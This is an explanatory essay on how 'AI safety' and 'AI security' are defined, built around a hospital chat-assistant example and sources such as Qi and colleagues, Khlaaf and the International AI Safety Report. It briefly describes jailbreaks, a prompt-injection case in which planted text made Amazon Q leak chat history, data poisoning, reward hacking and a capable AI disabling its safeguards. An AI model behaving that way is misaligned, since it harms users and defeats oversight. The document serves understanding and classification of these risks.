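# AI safety and AI security: what the two terms mean, where they overlap, and why buyers of assessments need to define them

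## The words safety and security before AI, and the basic terms

"AI safety" and "AI security" refer to two overlapping fields of research and to two kinds of commercial service. Both concern the harm that artificial intelligence systems can do or suffer. Researchers, governments and companies use the terms inconsistently. Some treat security as part of safety, some treat safety as part of security, and some keep the two separate. This inconsistency rarely matters in casual conversation, but it starts to matter when one of the terms is written into a contract.

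Suppose a hospital plans to offer its patients a chat assistant and orders an "AI safety assessment" from an outside firm. The firm spends two weeks testing jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to make a model do what its developers have forbidden, and reports how many worked. The hospital wanted to know how often the assistant gives wrong dosing advice to patients who ask honest questions. It also assumed someone would check whether an outsider could extract patient records through the assistant. The report covers neither question. The firm can still fairly call its work a safety assessment, because jailbreaks defeat measures that developers install for safety.

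*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that an assistant's record against attackers is separate from its record with ordinary users. The paper points out that the training and filters developers use to suppress harmful answers reduce accidental harm, even though attackers get round them easily. A jailbreak score, good or bad, would therefore not show how well the assistant behaves with honest patients. Qi and colleagues want any safety assessment to have a clear scope, because without one people expect the wrong things of the measures being tested.

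### How engineers separated the words

Engineers distinguished safety from security long before anyone applied the words to AI. In a nuclear power station, a cooling pump that wears out and lets the core overheat is a safety problem, while a saboteur who breaks in to wreck the pump is a security problem. According to Qi and colleagues, nuclear treaties and negotiations made the same distinction, with safety covering accidents and unintended harm and security covering malicious actors.

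Most engineering definitions distinguish safety from security by either the cause of the harm or its direction. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) uses cause. It defines safety as freedom from accidents or losses, and security as freedom from adversarial failures, meaning those caused by an opponent. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for Chinese technical vocabulary, uses direction, an idea it credits to Bloomfield and Rushby. In their view, safety concerns the harm a system does to its environment (everything outside the system, including people), and security concerns the harm the environment does to the system.

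A third formulation, in *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), has three parts: the thing worth protecting, the unwanted event, and whoever or whatever causes it. Safety concerns harm to people, animals or the natural environment caused by the system itself. Security concerns unauthorised access to information by an attacker. The worn-out pump fits the first definition and the stolen password fits the second, so it is easy to miss that the definitions differ in three separate ways. The saboteur's case fits neither fully, because the cause is an attacker, as in the security definition, but the people downwind of the reactor are among those the safety definition protects.

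Some cases involve only safety or only security. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU* gives two examples: a leak of personal information, which has no direct safety element, and a connected device that injures somebody after breaking for a reason unrelated to its software, which has no security element. Other definitions of safety do not mention the cause of the danger. *ISO 25010*, a standard for software quality, defines safety as the degree to which a product avoids, under defined conditions, a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. Read literally, this definition covers dangerous states caused by an attacker.

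The two professions also have different histories. Glesner, in *Safety and Security in and Through Practice*, traces safety to industrial accidents, insurance and the spread of probability calculations, and security to relations between states. Bieder and Pettersen Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, write that civilian industry had little to do with security until the end of the Cold War, except where it served national defence. They say the attacks of 11 September 2001 forced plant managers to plan for malicious acts as well as accidents. By then safety already had its own institutions and habits, which were different from those of security.

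The habits of safety and security can conflict. During fieldwork at a Belgian nuclear research centre, Glesner found that the entrance gate has to hold people back for access control but let everybody out in an evacuation. He describes similar conflicts between openness and secrecy, and between trusting staff and distrusting them. IRSN's *Approche comparative entre sûreté et sécurité nucléaires* (2009), a French risk institute's comparison of nuclear safety and security, also contrasts transparency with confidentiality, though it gives both fields the same final purpose of protecting people and the environment.

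Software has its own versions of the gate. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, list a number of them:

- Security engineers want to install a software fix as soon as a weakness appears. Safety engineers have to check the changed system again before they can vouch for it.
- Safety engineers like to have several backup systems of different makes, so that one fault cannot disable them all. To a security engineer each extra make brings another supplier and another possible way in.
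- Safety engineers publish accidents and near misses so that others can learn from them. Security engineers may hold details back while an attack is still going on, because the details could help the next attacker.

Because of these differences, a specialist in one job cannot simply take over the other. The differences do not make the jobs incompatible, and Menon and Vidalis discuss ways to reconcile them.

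### The SEMA framework

In *The SEMA referential framework*, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) reviewed the existing definitions of "safety" and "security". They focused on critical infrastructure, where engineers from several disciplines have to work together and may not notice that they mean different things by these words. They argued that clearing up the ambiguity early saves time during design and makes it less likely that a risk goes uncovered. Readers can use their framework to identify what a given speaker or sector means by either word, without having to choose one meaning as correct.

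The name comes from its two axes. One separates malicious causes from accidental ones. The other describes whether a harm starts in the system or its environment, and which of the two it affects. Bieder and Pettersen Gould find both axes in the wider literature. They also mention authors who combine the two and add a case that the simple definitions overlook, in which a system harms itself. The grid below applies both axes to an imaginary nuclear plant and counts the plant's staff as part of the system.

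| | Nobody intended it | Somebody intended it |
|---|---|---|
| The environment harms the system | A flood cuts the power to the cooling pumps | An intruder sabotages the cooling pumps |
| The system harms the environment | A worn valve lets radioactive steam escape | An employee releases radioactive steam on purpose |
| The system harms itself | A pump shakes its own pipework until it cracks | An employee wrecks a pump from inside the plant |

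The worn valve is a safety matter and the intruder is a security matter on both axes. The flood is a safety matter on the first axis because it is an accident, but a security matter on the second because the environment harms the system. The employee who releases steam is a security matter on the first axis and a safety matter on the second. The bottom row can't be classified on the second axis. People who now sort AI failures into safety and security use tests built from these same axes, so they face the same conflicts and gaps.

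Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet applied the map to the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks. They found inconsistencies and overlaps among the sectors' definitions. In a later paper, which Glesner quotes, Piètre-Cambacédès and Marc Bouissou wrote that the meanings of the words differ substantially between an electrical engineer, a computer scientist and a nuclear expert, and that "they can even swap in some cases". Their example of a swap is between nuclear security and electrical security. Nuclear security deals with theft and sabotage. Grid operators commonly call a grid secure if it keeps supplying customers after losing a line or a generator, whether the cause is a storm or sabotage. In data networks, security usually means preventing unauthorized access to information and services.

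Glesner thinks the malicious/accidental axis has gradually absorbed the other axis in academic writing, and he uses it himself. That may be right for the industrial literature he surveys, but it fits the AI literature less well. Qi and colleagues define the objectives of safety and security by the direction of the harm and introduce the attacker separately. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) also still uses direction as its short explanation of the difference.

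There is also a case for treating safety and security as one subject. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer whom Glesner quotes, observes that an explosion at a chemical plant does the same damage whether or not somebody intended it. After an earthquake and tsunami led to the 2011 nuclear disaster at Fukushima, Kim and Kang, whom Glesner also cites, made the related point that a terrorist group could cause something similar by disabling a plant's safety systems. The cause hardly matters to firefighters and doctors, but it matters more for prevention, because accidents and attacks call for different measures, such as better maintenance to keep pumps from wearing out and higher fences to keep out saboteurs.

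### Languages with one word for both

German *Sicherheit*, Swedish *säkerhet*, Chinese *anquan* and Russian *bezopasnost* can each mean either "safety" or "security". Speakers of these languages have to add something to the word to distinguish the two.

The Chinese and Russian words do not distinguish safety from security, which caused practical difficulty in nuclear cooperation. Qi and colleagues recount that when the United States considered which nuclear techniques to share with other countries, it often found safety techniques easier to transfer, because information about security could expose weaknesses in its own protection. The distinction therefore had to be explicit, above all in translation. For AI, Qi and colleagues worry about the opposite misunderstanding. American negotiators might propose an agreement on "AI safety" and mean it to include security, while their counterparts,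 used to separate talks on the two subjects in other fields, would be surprised to find security in it.

*Not All Anquan Is the Same* proposes that Chinese keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. A second word may not be enough, judging by French. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, complains that *sécurité* translates both English words and confuses even well-informed readers. The French announcement of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's book uses another word, *sûreté*, for security and keeps *sécurité* for safety. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* also uses *sûreté* for protection against malicious acts, but it makes an exception for nuclear power, where *sûreté nucléaire* means nuclear safety. French chemical engineers and reactor engineers therefore use the two words with opposite meanings.

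### The basic terms

Three everyday words have narrower meanings in this field. A hazard is a condition that can do harm whether or not anybody wants it to; Glesner's examples include radioactive waste and dangerous working conditions. He reserves "threat" for harm that somebody may intend. Risk combines the likelihood of an unwanted event with its consequences, and engineers often write it as a product:

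risk = likelihood × consequence

If a valve fails on average once in 1,000 years and each failure costs $10 million, multiplying likelihood by consequence gives a risk of $10,000 a year. If the equipment behind the valve doubles in value, the risk doubles to $20,000 a year, because the consequence doubles and the likelihood of failure stays the same. Doubling the money in a vault doubles the loss from a burglary but also gives burglars more reason to try, so the likelihood rises too and the risk more than doubles. Menon and Vidalis object to using the formula for attacks because it assumes that likelihood and consequence are independent, when an attacker's motives connect them. The likelihood of an attack also changes with circumstances, such as whether a weakness has become public, so past records are a weaker guide to attacks than to failures from wear. Security assessments typically do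 not put numbers on an attacker's motivation, though some parts of a safety analysis can be quantified quite precisely.

The table gives the remaining terms alongside these three. Most of the examples use the hospital's assistant.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A condition, object or activity that can do harm | The assistant answers questions about doses and sometimes gets them wrong |
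| Threat | A possible harm that somebody may intend | A fraudster may want the patients' records |
| Risk | The likelihood of an unwanted event combined with its consequences | A wrong dose is rare, but could kill |
| Adversary | A person or group that tries to make a system fail; also "attacker" | The fraudster, once he starts trying |
| Confidentiality | Only people with permission can see the information | One patient cannot read another's chats |
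| Integrity | Data and systems stay free of unauthorised changes, and the system does its intended job | No outsider can alter the hospital's table of doses |
| Availability | The system works when its users need it | The assistant keeps answering while somebody floods it with junk requests |
| Model weights | The numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it behaves | A thief who copies the weights can run the model on his own computers |
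| Alignment | Making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend | A robot with orders to leave no visible mess cleans the room, and does not switch off its own camera |
| Guardrail | A trained refusal, filter or rule meant to stop an AI system from producing certain outputs or actions | The assistant refuses to write prescriptions |
| Jailbreak | An input by which a user gets a model to do what its guardrails forbid | A patient rewords the request until the assistant writes the prescription |
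| Prompt injection | Text in a model's input that makes it follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's | A web page that the assistant reads contains an order to pass on the patient's details |
| AI red teaming | Probing an AI system for failures by acting as an adversary | Testers spend a week trying to get forbidden answers |
| Penetration test | An authorised attempt to break into a computer system within agreed limits | Testers try to reach the patient database from the public website |

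Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the standard properties to protect in information security. In an AI system they apply to more than the files on a server. Qi and colleagues point out that models memorise parts of their training data, and that researchers have recovered long passages of it word for word, even from chatbots already in public use. The operator's standing instructions to a model can leak in a similar way. Integrity also covers the training data, since an attacker who alters a small part of it can plant errors or hidden behaviour in the finished model.

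Jailbreaks and prompt injection, which readers often confuse, differ in who attacks whom. In a jailbreak the user works against the developer's rules, whereas in prompt injection the user may be the victim and need not have typed anything unusual. Qi and colleagues class both as attacks on integrity, because both stop the system from doing its intended job. They also cite a demonstration in which an attack on integrity led to a loss of confidentiality. Planted text could make Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses, produce a link that sent the user's chat history to an attacker when the user clicked on it.

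Alignment is the loosest term in the table. Qi and colleagues use it both for a model's refusal of unlawful requests and for the much larger question of whether the model's goals are the ones people meant to give it. Under that usage, the hospital's firm could defensibly have called its two weeks of jailbreaks an alignment test.

The firm did AI red teaming, which companies sell for both safety and security purposes. A penetration test would have been more relevant to the hospital's worry about patient records, if the agreed scope included the assistant and the systems behind it. Neither method measures how often an honest patient gets a wrong dose. To find that out, someone has to ask the assistant many ordinary questions and have a pharmacist check the answers.

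## What people mean by "AI safety" and "AI security"

Writers on AI use "AI safety" in at least four senses. It can mean preventing accidents, aligning AI systems and keeping control of them, filtering their content, or all of these plus preventing misuse. "AI security" has at least three senses: protecting AI systems from attackers, protecting the public from attacks made with AI, and using AI to defend computers.

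Some definitions describe a property of a system, while others describe a field of research. A hospital that asks whether its chat assistant is safe is asking about a property. A definition of the field might help the hospital decide which researchers to consult, but it won't help anyone decide what to test.

### Preventing accidents

The accident sense is closest to the older engineering use of "safety". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda, describes its subject as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI ..." (quoted in Harding and Kirk-Giannini, *What Is AI Safety?*, 2025).

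*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists the five problems on that agenda. A cleaning robot could run into all of them:

- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because the vase stands between it and the dirt.
- Reward hacking: it earns points for every mess it clears up, so it makes new messes.
- Scalable oversight: its owner can't inspect every room after every clean.
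- Safe exploration: while learning to mop, it tries a wet mop on an electrical socket.
- Robustness to distributional shift: it learned its job in an office, and its habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice to a user who relies on it, because of limitations in its training data. Under the paper's definitions, this would be a security matter if an attacker had planted the wrong advice.

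They explain the difference with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes the number, and if the two don't match, he knows that noise has damaged the message. The checksum is useless against Eve, who intercepts the message, rewrites it and computes a new checksum to fit. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a code that depends on a secret key. Testing the hospital's assistant on a thousand ordinary questions is like using a checksum. The test can find common mistakes, but it is weak evidence that the assistant will withstand someone looking for the one question that breaks it.

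In the accident sense, AI safety covers unintended harm of any size. Lin and colleagues include the possibility that a future system with superhuman abilities pursues the wrong objective and causes irreversible damage, because that damage would also be unintended. Many researchers treat this possibility as the main subject of AI safety.

### Alignment and loss of control

*Mind the Gap!* traces AI safety back to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at almost all mental tasks) as a threat to humanity's existence. In this tradition, AI safety means giving advanced systems the goals people want them to have and making sure people can still correct or stop them.

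Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a typical statement of the worry by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He fears that developers might build autonomous agents far more intelligent than humans, with goals that conflict with human ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can acquire a wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the developer's stated objective only roughly matches what the developer wants, as with the robot that earns points for clearing messes. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a goal that fits all its training examples but is wrong in other situations. Bostrom also argues that many different goals would lead a capable agent to gather resources, because resources help with almost anything, so even a harmless-sounding goal could bring the agent into conflict with people.

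Bengio and colleagues' glossary defines alignment so that the intentions, values or norms a system should follow can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Anyone who claims that a system is "aligned" therefore has to say with whom. The glossary defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it.

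Alignment and control often appear together, but a system can lack one and still have the other. A chatbot that flatters its users and confirms their mistakes is misaligned with its developer's wishes, yet the developer can retrain it or switch it off. Conversely, Bengio and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer steer the outcome. This could happen even if every system did what its user asked.

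This sense excludes errors caused by missing information rather than by the system's goals, such as the hospital's assistant getting a dose wrong because it was never given the right one. Some researchers narrow the subject further, to catastrophes caused by future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that this makes bias, toxic content, misinformation and harm to privacy marginal to the field.

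### Whether alignment is a form of safety

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that alignment is a kind of system requirement, not a form of safety. Khlaaf wrote the paper for Trail of Bits, a firm that sells security assessments, and she starts from the vocabulary of safety engineering. In that vocabulary, a system requirement states what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders. Alignment requires a system's goals and behaviour to match human values. Khlaaf classes it as a system requirement because what stakeholders want is itself a matter of human values.

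Safety engineers then suppose that the system meets its requirements, look for harm it could still do, and add functions that make that harm rarer or less severe. They also look for harm the system could do if it tries to meet its requirements and fails. Khlaaf complains that AI developers have skipped this work by treating "the system does what we meant it to do" as proof of safety.

The hospital could easily make this mistake. Suppose it requires the assistant to state the standard adult dose of any common medicine quickly and in plain words, and it always does. A patient with failing kidneys asks about a painkiller, takes the standard dose and falls ill because her body clears the drug too slowly. The assistant met its requirement, but a safety engineer would have gone through the hazards beforehand and added a question about kidney disease or a referral to the pharmacist.

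Khlaaf argues that a system's builders need risk assessments and additional oversight even if the requirement itself includes avoiding harm, because systems that meet well-meant specifications still produce harms that nobody had explored. She thinks this is especially likely with AI because of its complexity, its scale and its unknown ways of failing.

It is hard to dispute that safety takes more than alignment. Khlaaf also makes the stronger claim that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, but her own account gives some reason to doubt this. She accepts that a system can do harm by failing to do what was intended. Work that makes such failures rarer prevents harm, so it seems odd to place that work outside safety.

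The strongest reply from the alignment side concerns the word "intent". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, says its research is needed because the objectives people assign to a system may not capture their real objectives. On this view the hospital's assistant was misaligned, because it followed the written requirement but missed what the hospital wanted, which was for patients to get well. Khlaaf's kind of counterexample is then an instance of the problem alignment researchers study. She could answer that nobody knows what the hospital "really wanted" for kidney patients until somebody has worked through the hazards, which is the risk assessment she is asking for. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whose intentions alignment refers to, and whether they include unwritten ones.

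Alignment researchers can also question the added safety functions. A referral to the pharmacist works because the assistant can't get around it and has no goal that doing so would serve. Ngo worries about systems that become better than people at the tasks people rely on to keep control. If such a system had the wrong goals, it might disable its safeguards, so the safeguards would depend on alignment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue against treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm done by autonomous agents. This objection is stronger for highly capable agents than for a hospital's chat assistant, where Khlaaf's procedure would catch problems that an alignment test could easily miss.

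### Content safety

Content safety means preventing or filtering outputs that are toxic, illegal or otherwise unwanted by the operator. Qi and colleagues mention two tools for this, OpenAI's moderation API and Llama Guard, which filter both a model's inputs and its outputs.

What counts as unwanted depends on the operator. A hospital may want its assistant to talk frankly about overdoses, while the maker of a children's homework helper may block the same sentences. A content filter's good score on a standard test therefore doesn't show that the filter suits a particular buyer.

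Content filters typically target material such as hate speech. They will normally pass a polite wrong answer, such as "take two tablets every four hours" where that dose is dangerous, so an assistant could follow every content rule and still accidentally poison someone.

Filters also deal with dangerous instructions, which is where content safety overlaps with the prevention of misuse. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they are trained on. Developers can use the same kind of filter against both, but a filter that judges only the text can't tell whether a question about poisons comes from a novelist or a poisoner.

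### Misuse and the umbrella sense

Misuse is a person's use of an AI system with the intention of harming others. It doesn't require breaking into the system or getting round its guardrails. A fraudster who asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in his letters is misusing it. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice in good faith isn't misusing it, and neither is a bored teenager who provokes one into swearing, although Qi and colleagues note that casual users do sometimes cause harmful behaviour out of curiosity or for amusement.

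Lin and colleagues use "misuse" more loosely. They speak of misuse "in a safety context" when a system's own shortcomings lead to harm while a well-meaning person is using it. By that definition, the trusting patient's case would also be misuse, and a "misuse assessment" might consist entirely of tests with well-meaning users.

The umbrella sense of AI safety covers both accidents and misuse. Its best-known source is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The second edition changed the definition of safety but not that of security.

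| Term | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoiding harmful outputs. The examples are giving users dangerous information, being used for nefarious purposes, and costly malfunctions where the stakes are high | "being unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions" |
| Security | Resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the model's source code | The same |
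| Robustness | Behaving safely in a wide range of circumstances | The same, with an added note that this includes withstanding users who deliberately try to make the system act harmfully |
| Malicious use | Employing AI to cause harm intentionally | The same in substance |

The new definition of safety no longer mentions outputs, which suits AI agents because they take actions as well as answer questions. If an agent deletes a hospital's appointment records, people could argue about whether the deletion is an "output", but it is clearly a harm. The change from "avoiding" to "unlikely" also matters for testing. On a strict reading of the old definition, a system fails after one harmful answer. Under the new one, testers would ask how often harm occurs, though the definition doesn't specify how rare it has to be.

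The 2025 definition of safety already included misuse, through the phrase about nefarious purposes, so the 2026 wording only makes it more prominent. Neither edition's glossary defines "misuse". The closest entry is "malicious use", which is slightly broader than the definition of misuse above because it doesn't require the harm to fall on somebody else.

Under the 2026 edition's note on robustness, resisting malicious users is part of behaving safely, so a jailbreak would be a safety matter. The edition's definition of security covers technical interference and doesn't mention jailbreaks. Qi and colleagues would class a jailbreak as an attack on the system's integrity, and so as a security matter.

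Even the report's broad definition of safety doesn't cover every risk it discusses. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the last group includes effects on jobs and on human autonomy. The glossary's definition leaves out a model that replaces clerks by doing their work well, because the model hasn't malfunctioned and nobody has used it maliciously. The second edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, environmental impact, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. A buyer who cites the report in a contract should say which edition, and should not assume that its definition of safety includes all the risks in the report.

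Lin and colleagues accept that a broad use of "AI safety" can serve public discussion and high-level policy, but they think the term has become too vague for choosing research methods and safeguards. It can also be used more broadly than in Bengio's report. *AI Safety* (2024), a critical essay on the term, describes a reading in which safety includes preventing hackers from making a system behave unexpectedly, so that much of the protection of AI systems also counts as safety.

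System safety is a field that studies whole systems, including the people and organisations in them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the 2025 report from that field, holds that people can design safety only into and across such systems, never solely into a model, and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Khlaaf gives a practical reason for a similar view. Engineers judge safety against a description of the conditions in which a system will operate, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess all their risks. The hospital's assistant is easier to assess than the model inside it, because the hospital can say who will use the assistant and for what.

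### A philosophical case for a wide definition

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask what "AI safety" ought to mean. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. According to them, many researchers would say they already accept this definition, but in practice treat work on bias or privacy as something else.

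Their method is conceptual engineering, which means judging a concept by how well it serves its purposes and improving it if necessary. They say the concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and that using it should help reduce harm. They compare their proposal with two rivals, one that limits AI safety to catastrophes from future systems and one that limits it to the methods of safety engineering.

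Both rival definitions exclude work that nearly everyone counts as AI safety. The definition based on future catastrophe doesn't naturally cover much of the research on interpretability, which tries to understand how a model arrives at its answers, because that research concerns present systems as much as future ones. The engineering definition leaves out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would have reason to seek power, because such work doesn't use engineering methods.

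Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how three definitions would affect harm by imagining a research community organised around each one. The community with the wide definition funds projects and consults experts according to how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The other two automatically give some useful projects lower priority because, under their definitions, the harm is too small or too near, or the method is wrong. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the wide definition would reduce harm most.

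Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that this community would neglect catastrophes. They answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it wouldn't. Their argument is weaker where it stipulates that the first community ranks projects by merit. A real field with a very wide subject might follow fashion or public attention, and a narrower one might do better by concentrating its efforts. Their explanatory case for the wide definition is stronger because it doesn't depend on predicting how researchers will behave.

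Even the wide definition excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power over AI, transparency that people value for its own sake, and work on the good that AI could do. It includes research on large-scale terrorism with AI and on resistance to attackers, as long as the aim is to prevent harm from AI systems. Protecting a company's model only to keep a commercial secret seems to fall outside the definition, although it might involve the same security measures.

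### The three meanings of "AI security"

The Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft of guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers all three senses of "AI security". It labels them Secure, Thwart and Defend, which a NIST presentation describes as securing AI in the enterprise, protecting the enterprise from AI, and using AI to protect the enterprise. NIST invited comments on the draft until 30 January 2026.

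Most technical writers mean the protection of AI systems. Lin and colleagues define AI security in this sense as a system's resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations, so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Their account has three elements: an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit. The attacks they list include several that ordinary software doesn't face in the same form:

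- Data poisoning: the attacker tampers with the training data.
- Evasion: the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it.
- Model inversion and membership inference: the attacker works back from a model's behaviour to sensitive training data, or finds out whether a particular patient's record was in it.
- Model extraction: the attacker steals a proprietary model, for instance by asking it many questions and training a copy on the answers.

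Definitions differ in detail even within this sense. Bengio and colleagues refer to "technical interference" without mentioning an attacker's intent. Cisco (2025), a vendor, adds accountability to the usual properties.

Governments may use "AI security" to mean protecting the public or the state from attacks that AI makes possible. Kyle (2025), the British minister responsible, used the term this way in *Letter AI Security Institute* to explain why the AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute. He listed the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and enable fraud and child sexual abuse. Bengio and colleagues discuss several of the same dangers under "safety", so a reader could wrongly conclude from the terms that the two documents cover different subjects.

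The boundaries of this sense are unclear. In its written statement on the change (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025), the British government warns that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people. Concern about the models themselves is close to the fear of losing control, which researchers normally class as safety. NIST's version is narrower and covers only cyberattacks that use AI, which can also target organisations that use no AI.

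The third sense is the use of AI for defence. NIST's examples include detecting and analysing threats and responding automatically to incidents. A hospital might use a model to detect when a nurse's account downloads thousands of records at three in the morning. A vendor can reasonably sell this software as "AI security", but it doesn't protect the hospital's chat assistant unless somebody sets it up to do so. The model also needs protection, because an attacker who can interfere with its detection can download the records unnoticed. The National Law Review notes that NIST's draft calls for human oversight of such systems, partly so that organisations stay within the law.

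### How a well-protected model can help an attacker

Protecting an AI system and protecting the public from attacks made with AI can conflict. Suppose a developer protects a chatbot so well that nobody can steal its weights, tamper with its training data or interrupt its service. A fraudster opens an ordinary account and asks for a courteous letter inviting bank customers to confirm their details. Banks send letters of this kind, so the request breaks no rule and needs no jailbreak. The chatbot writes the letter, which is its intended job, and its confidentiality, integrity and availability remain intact.

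Some protective measures would help him. High availability lets him use the chatbot whenever he needs it. If the developer encrypts conversations so that its own staff can't read them, honest users gain privacy, but the staff can no longer notice that one account has asked for letters in the names of forty banks.

Conversely, a model that predicts demand for hospital laundry might run on a server so poorly secured that a rival could copy it in an afternoon, but the model would offer very little to anyone planning an attack on the public.

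The two aims coincide when an attacker has to steal a model before misusing it. Bengio and colleagues write that poor cybersecurity could make it easier for malicious people to obtain an AI system and misuse it. A thief with a copy of the weights can try to train away the model's refusals without the developer seeing. In such cases, securing the weights protects the public as well as the developer.

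People can also misuse a model without stealing it. Bengio and colleagues report that, according to AI companies' own analyses, malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. Several companies also added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards limit what a model will do for its users, which protecting the weights from theft would not. If a supplier promises AI security and means only that its model is hard to steal or tamper with, the promise does not cover what customers can do with the model.

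### The seven senses

| Sense | Definition | A user of this sense | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety as accident prevention | Avoiding unintended harm, even when inputs, goals, data or conditions are uncertain | Lin and colleagues | The assistant gives an honest patient a wrong dose | An attacker plants the wrong dose |
| Safety as alignment and control | Giving AI systems the goals people intend, and keeping the ability to correct or stop them | Ngo, whom Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote | An agent pursues a goal its developer never meant it to have | The assistant gets a dose wrong because it lacks the information |
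| Content safety | Preventing or filtering outputs that are toxic, illegal or otherwise unwanted by the operator | OpenAI, for its moderation API | A filter blocks hate speech | A polite answer contains a wrong dose |
| Safety as an umbrella | Being unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction | Bengio and colleagues | A wrong dose, and a fraudster's use of a chatbot | A theft of source code that leads to no further harm |
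| Security as protection of AI systems | Preserving a system's confidentiality, integrity and availability against intentional attacks | Lin and colleagues | A rival steals the model's weights | A fraudster uses an ordinary account without breaking any rule |
| Security as protection from AI-enabled attacks | Protecting the public or the state from people who use AI to attack them | Kyle | A criminal uses AI to develop a chemical weapon | A rival corrupts the training data of a film recommender |
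| Security as defence with AI | Using AI to protect computers and networks | NIST, under the label "Defend" | A model spots a suspicious download of patient records | Engineers protect that model from tampering |

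## Four tests for telling the two apart

The seven senses describe how people use the terms but don't settle how to label a particular failure. Writers on AI have proposed several rules for that, and four recur. The intent test depends on whether anyone meant to cause the harm. The direction test depends on whether the system harms its surroundings or the surroundings harm the system. The method test depends on how people study the problem, and the design test on whether the system was working as its designers planned.

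### The intent test

Under the intent test, a failure is a security matter if someone caused it on purpose and a safety matter if nobody did. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, calls a version of this split conventional but not universal. In his version, misbehaviour is a safety matter if it follows innocent input and a security matter if it follows malicious input.

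Lin and colleagues make a detailed case for the test. Their argument has three premises:

1. Accidents and attacks can produce the same harm, such as dangerous medical advice.
2. Accidents and attacks need different remedies. In slides from October 2025, Lin and colleagues prescribe better training and alignment against the accident, and input checks and filters against the attack.
3. The labels should separate problems that need different remedies, so that researchers choose suitable methods and funders know what they are paying for.

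If all three hold, the harm can't decide the label, because it may be identical in both cases. The cause has to decide it.

The checksum story about Alice, Bob and Eve supports the second premise. Suppose Alice is a pharmacist who sends Bob a dose of 250 milligrams. As a toy checksum, she adds up the digits and sends the last digit of the total, 7, along with the dose. If noise turns 250 into 258, Bob's total is 15, which ends in 5 instead of 7, so he asks Alice to send the dose again. The toy checksum misses some errors. For example, the digits of 340 also add up to 7. If noise scrambled the whole number at random, about one wrong dose in ten would get through. A longer checksum would make such misses much rarer.

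Eve gets through every time by changing the dose to 950, adding up the digits and sending a 4 as the checksum. A longer checksum doesn't stop her, because she can compute that too. Lin and colleagues write the checksum as S = CRC(m), which anyone can work out from the message m. The keyed code that exposes her changes is called a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), where k is the secret key that Alice and Bob share.

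The premise holds for messages, because Alice could improve her checksum for years without making Eve's job any harder. It is less clear-cut for AI, where no defence works as reliably as the secret key. Rescorla writes that nobody yet knows how to eliminate the risk of an attacker triggering misbehaviour through a model's input. The remedies also overlap. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some techniques for making models more robust help against both accidents and attacks. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), a survey, reports that engineering guidelines separate natural disturbances from adversarial ones, while machine-learning researchers often use "safety" loosely to mean a model's dependability against adversaries. The survey itself treats training against adversarial inputs as a safety strategy, whether or not an adversary helped produce them.

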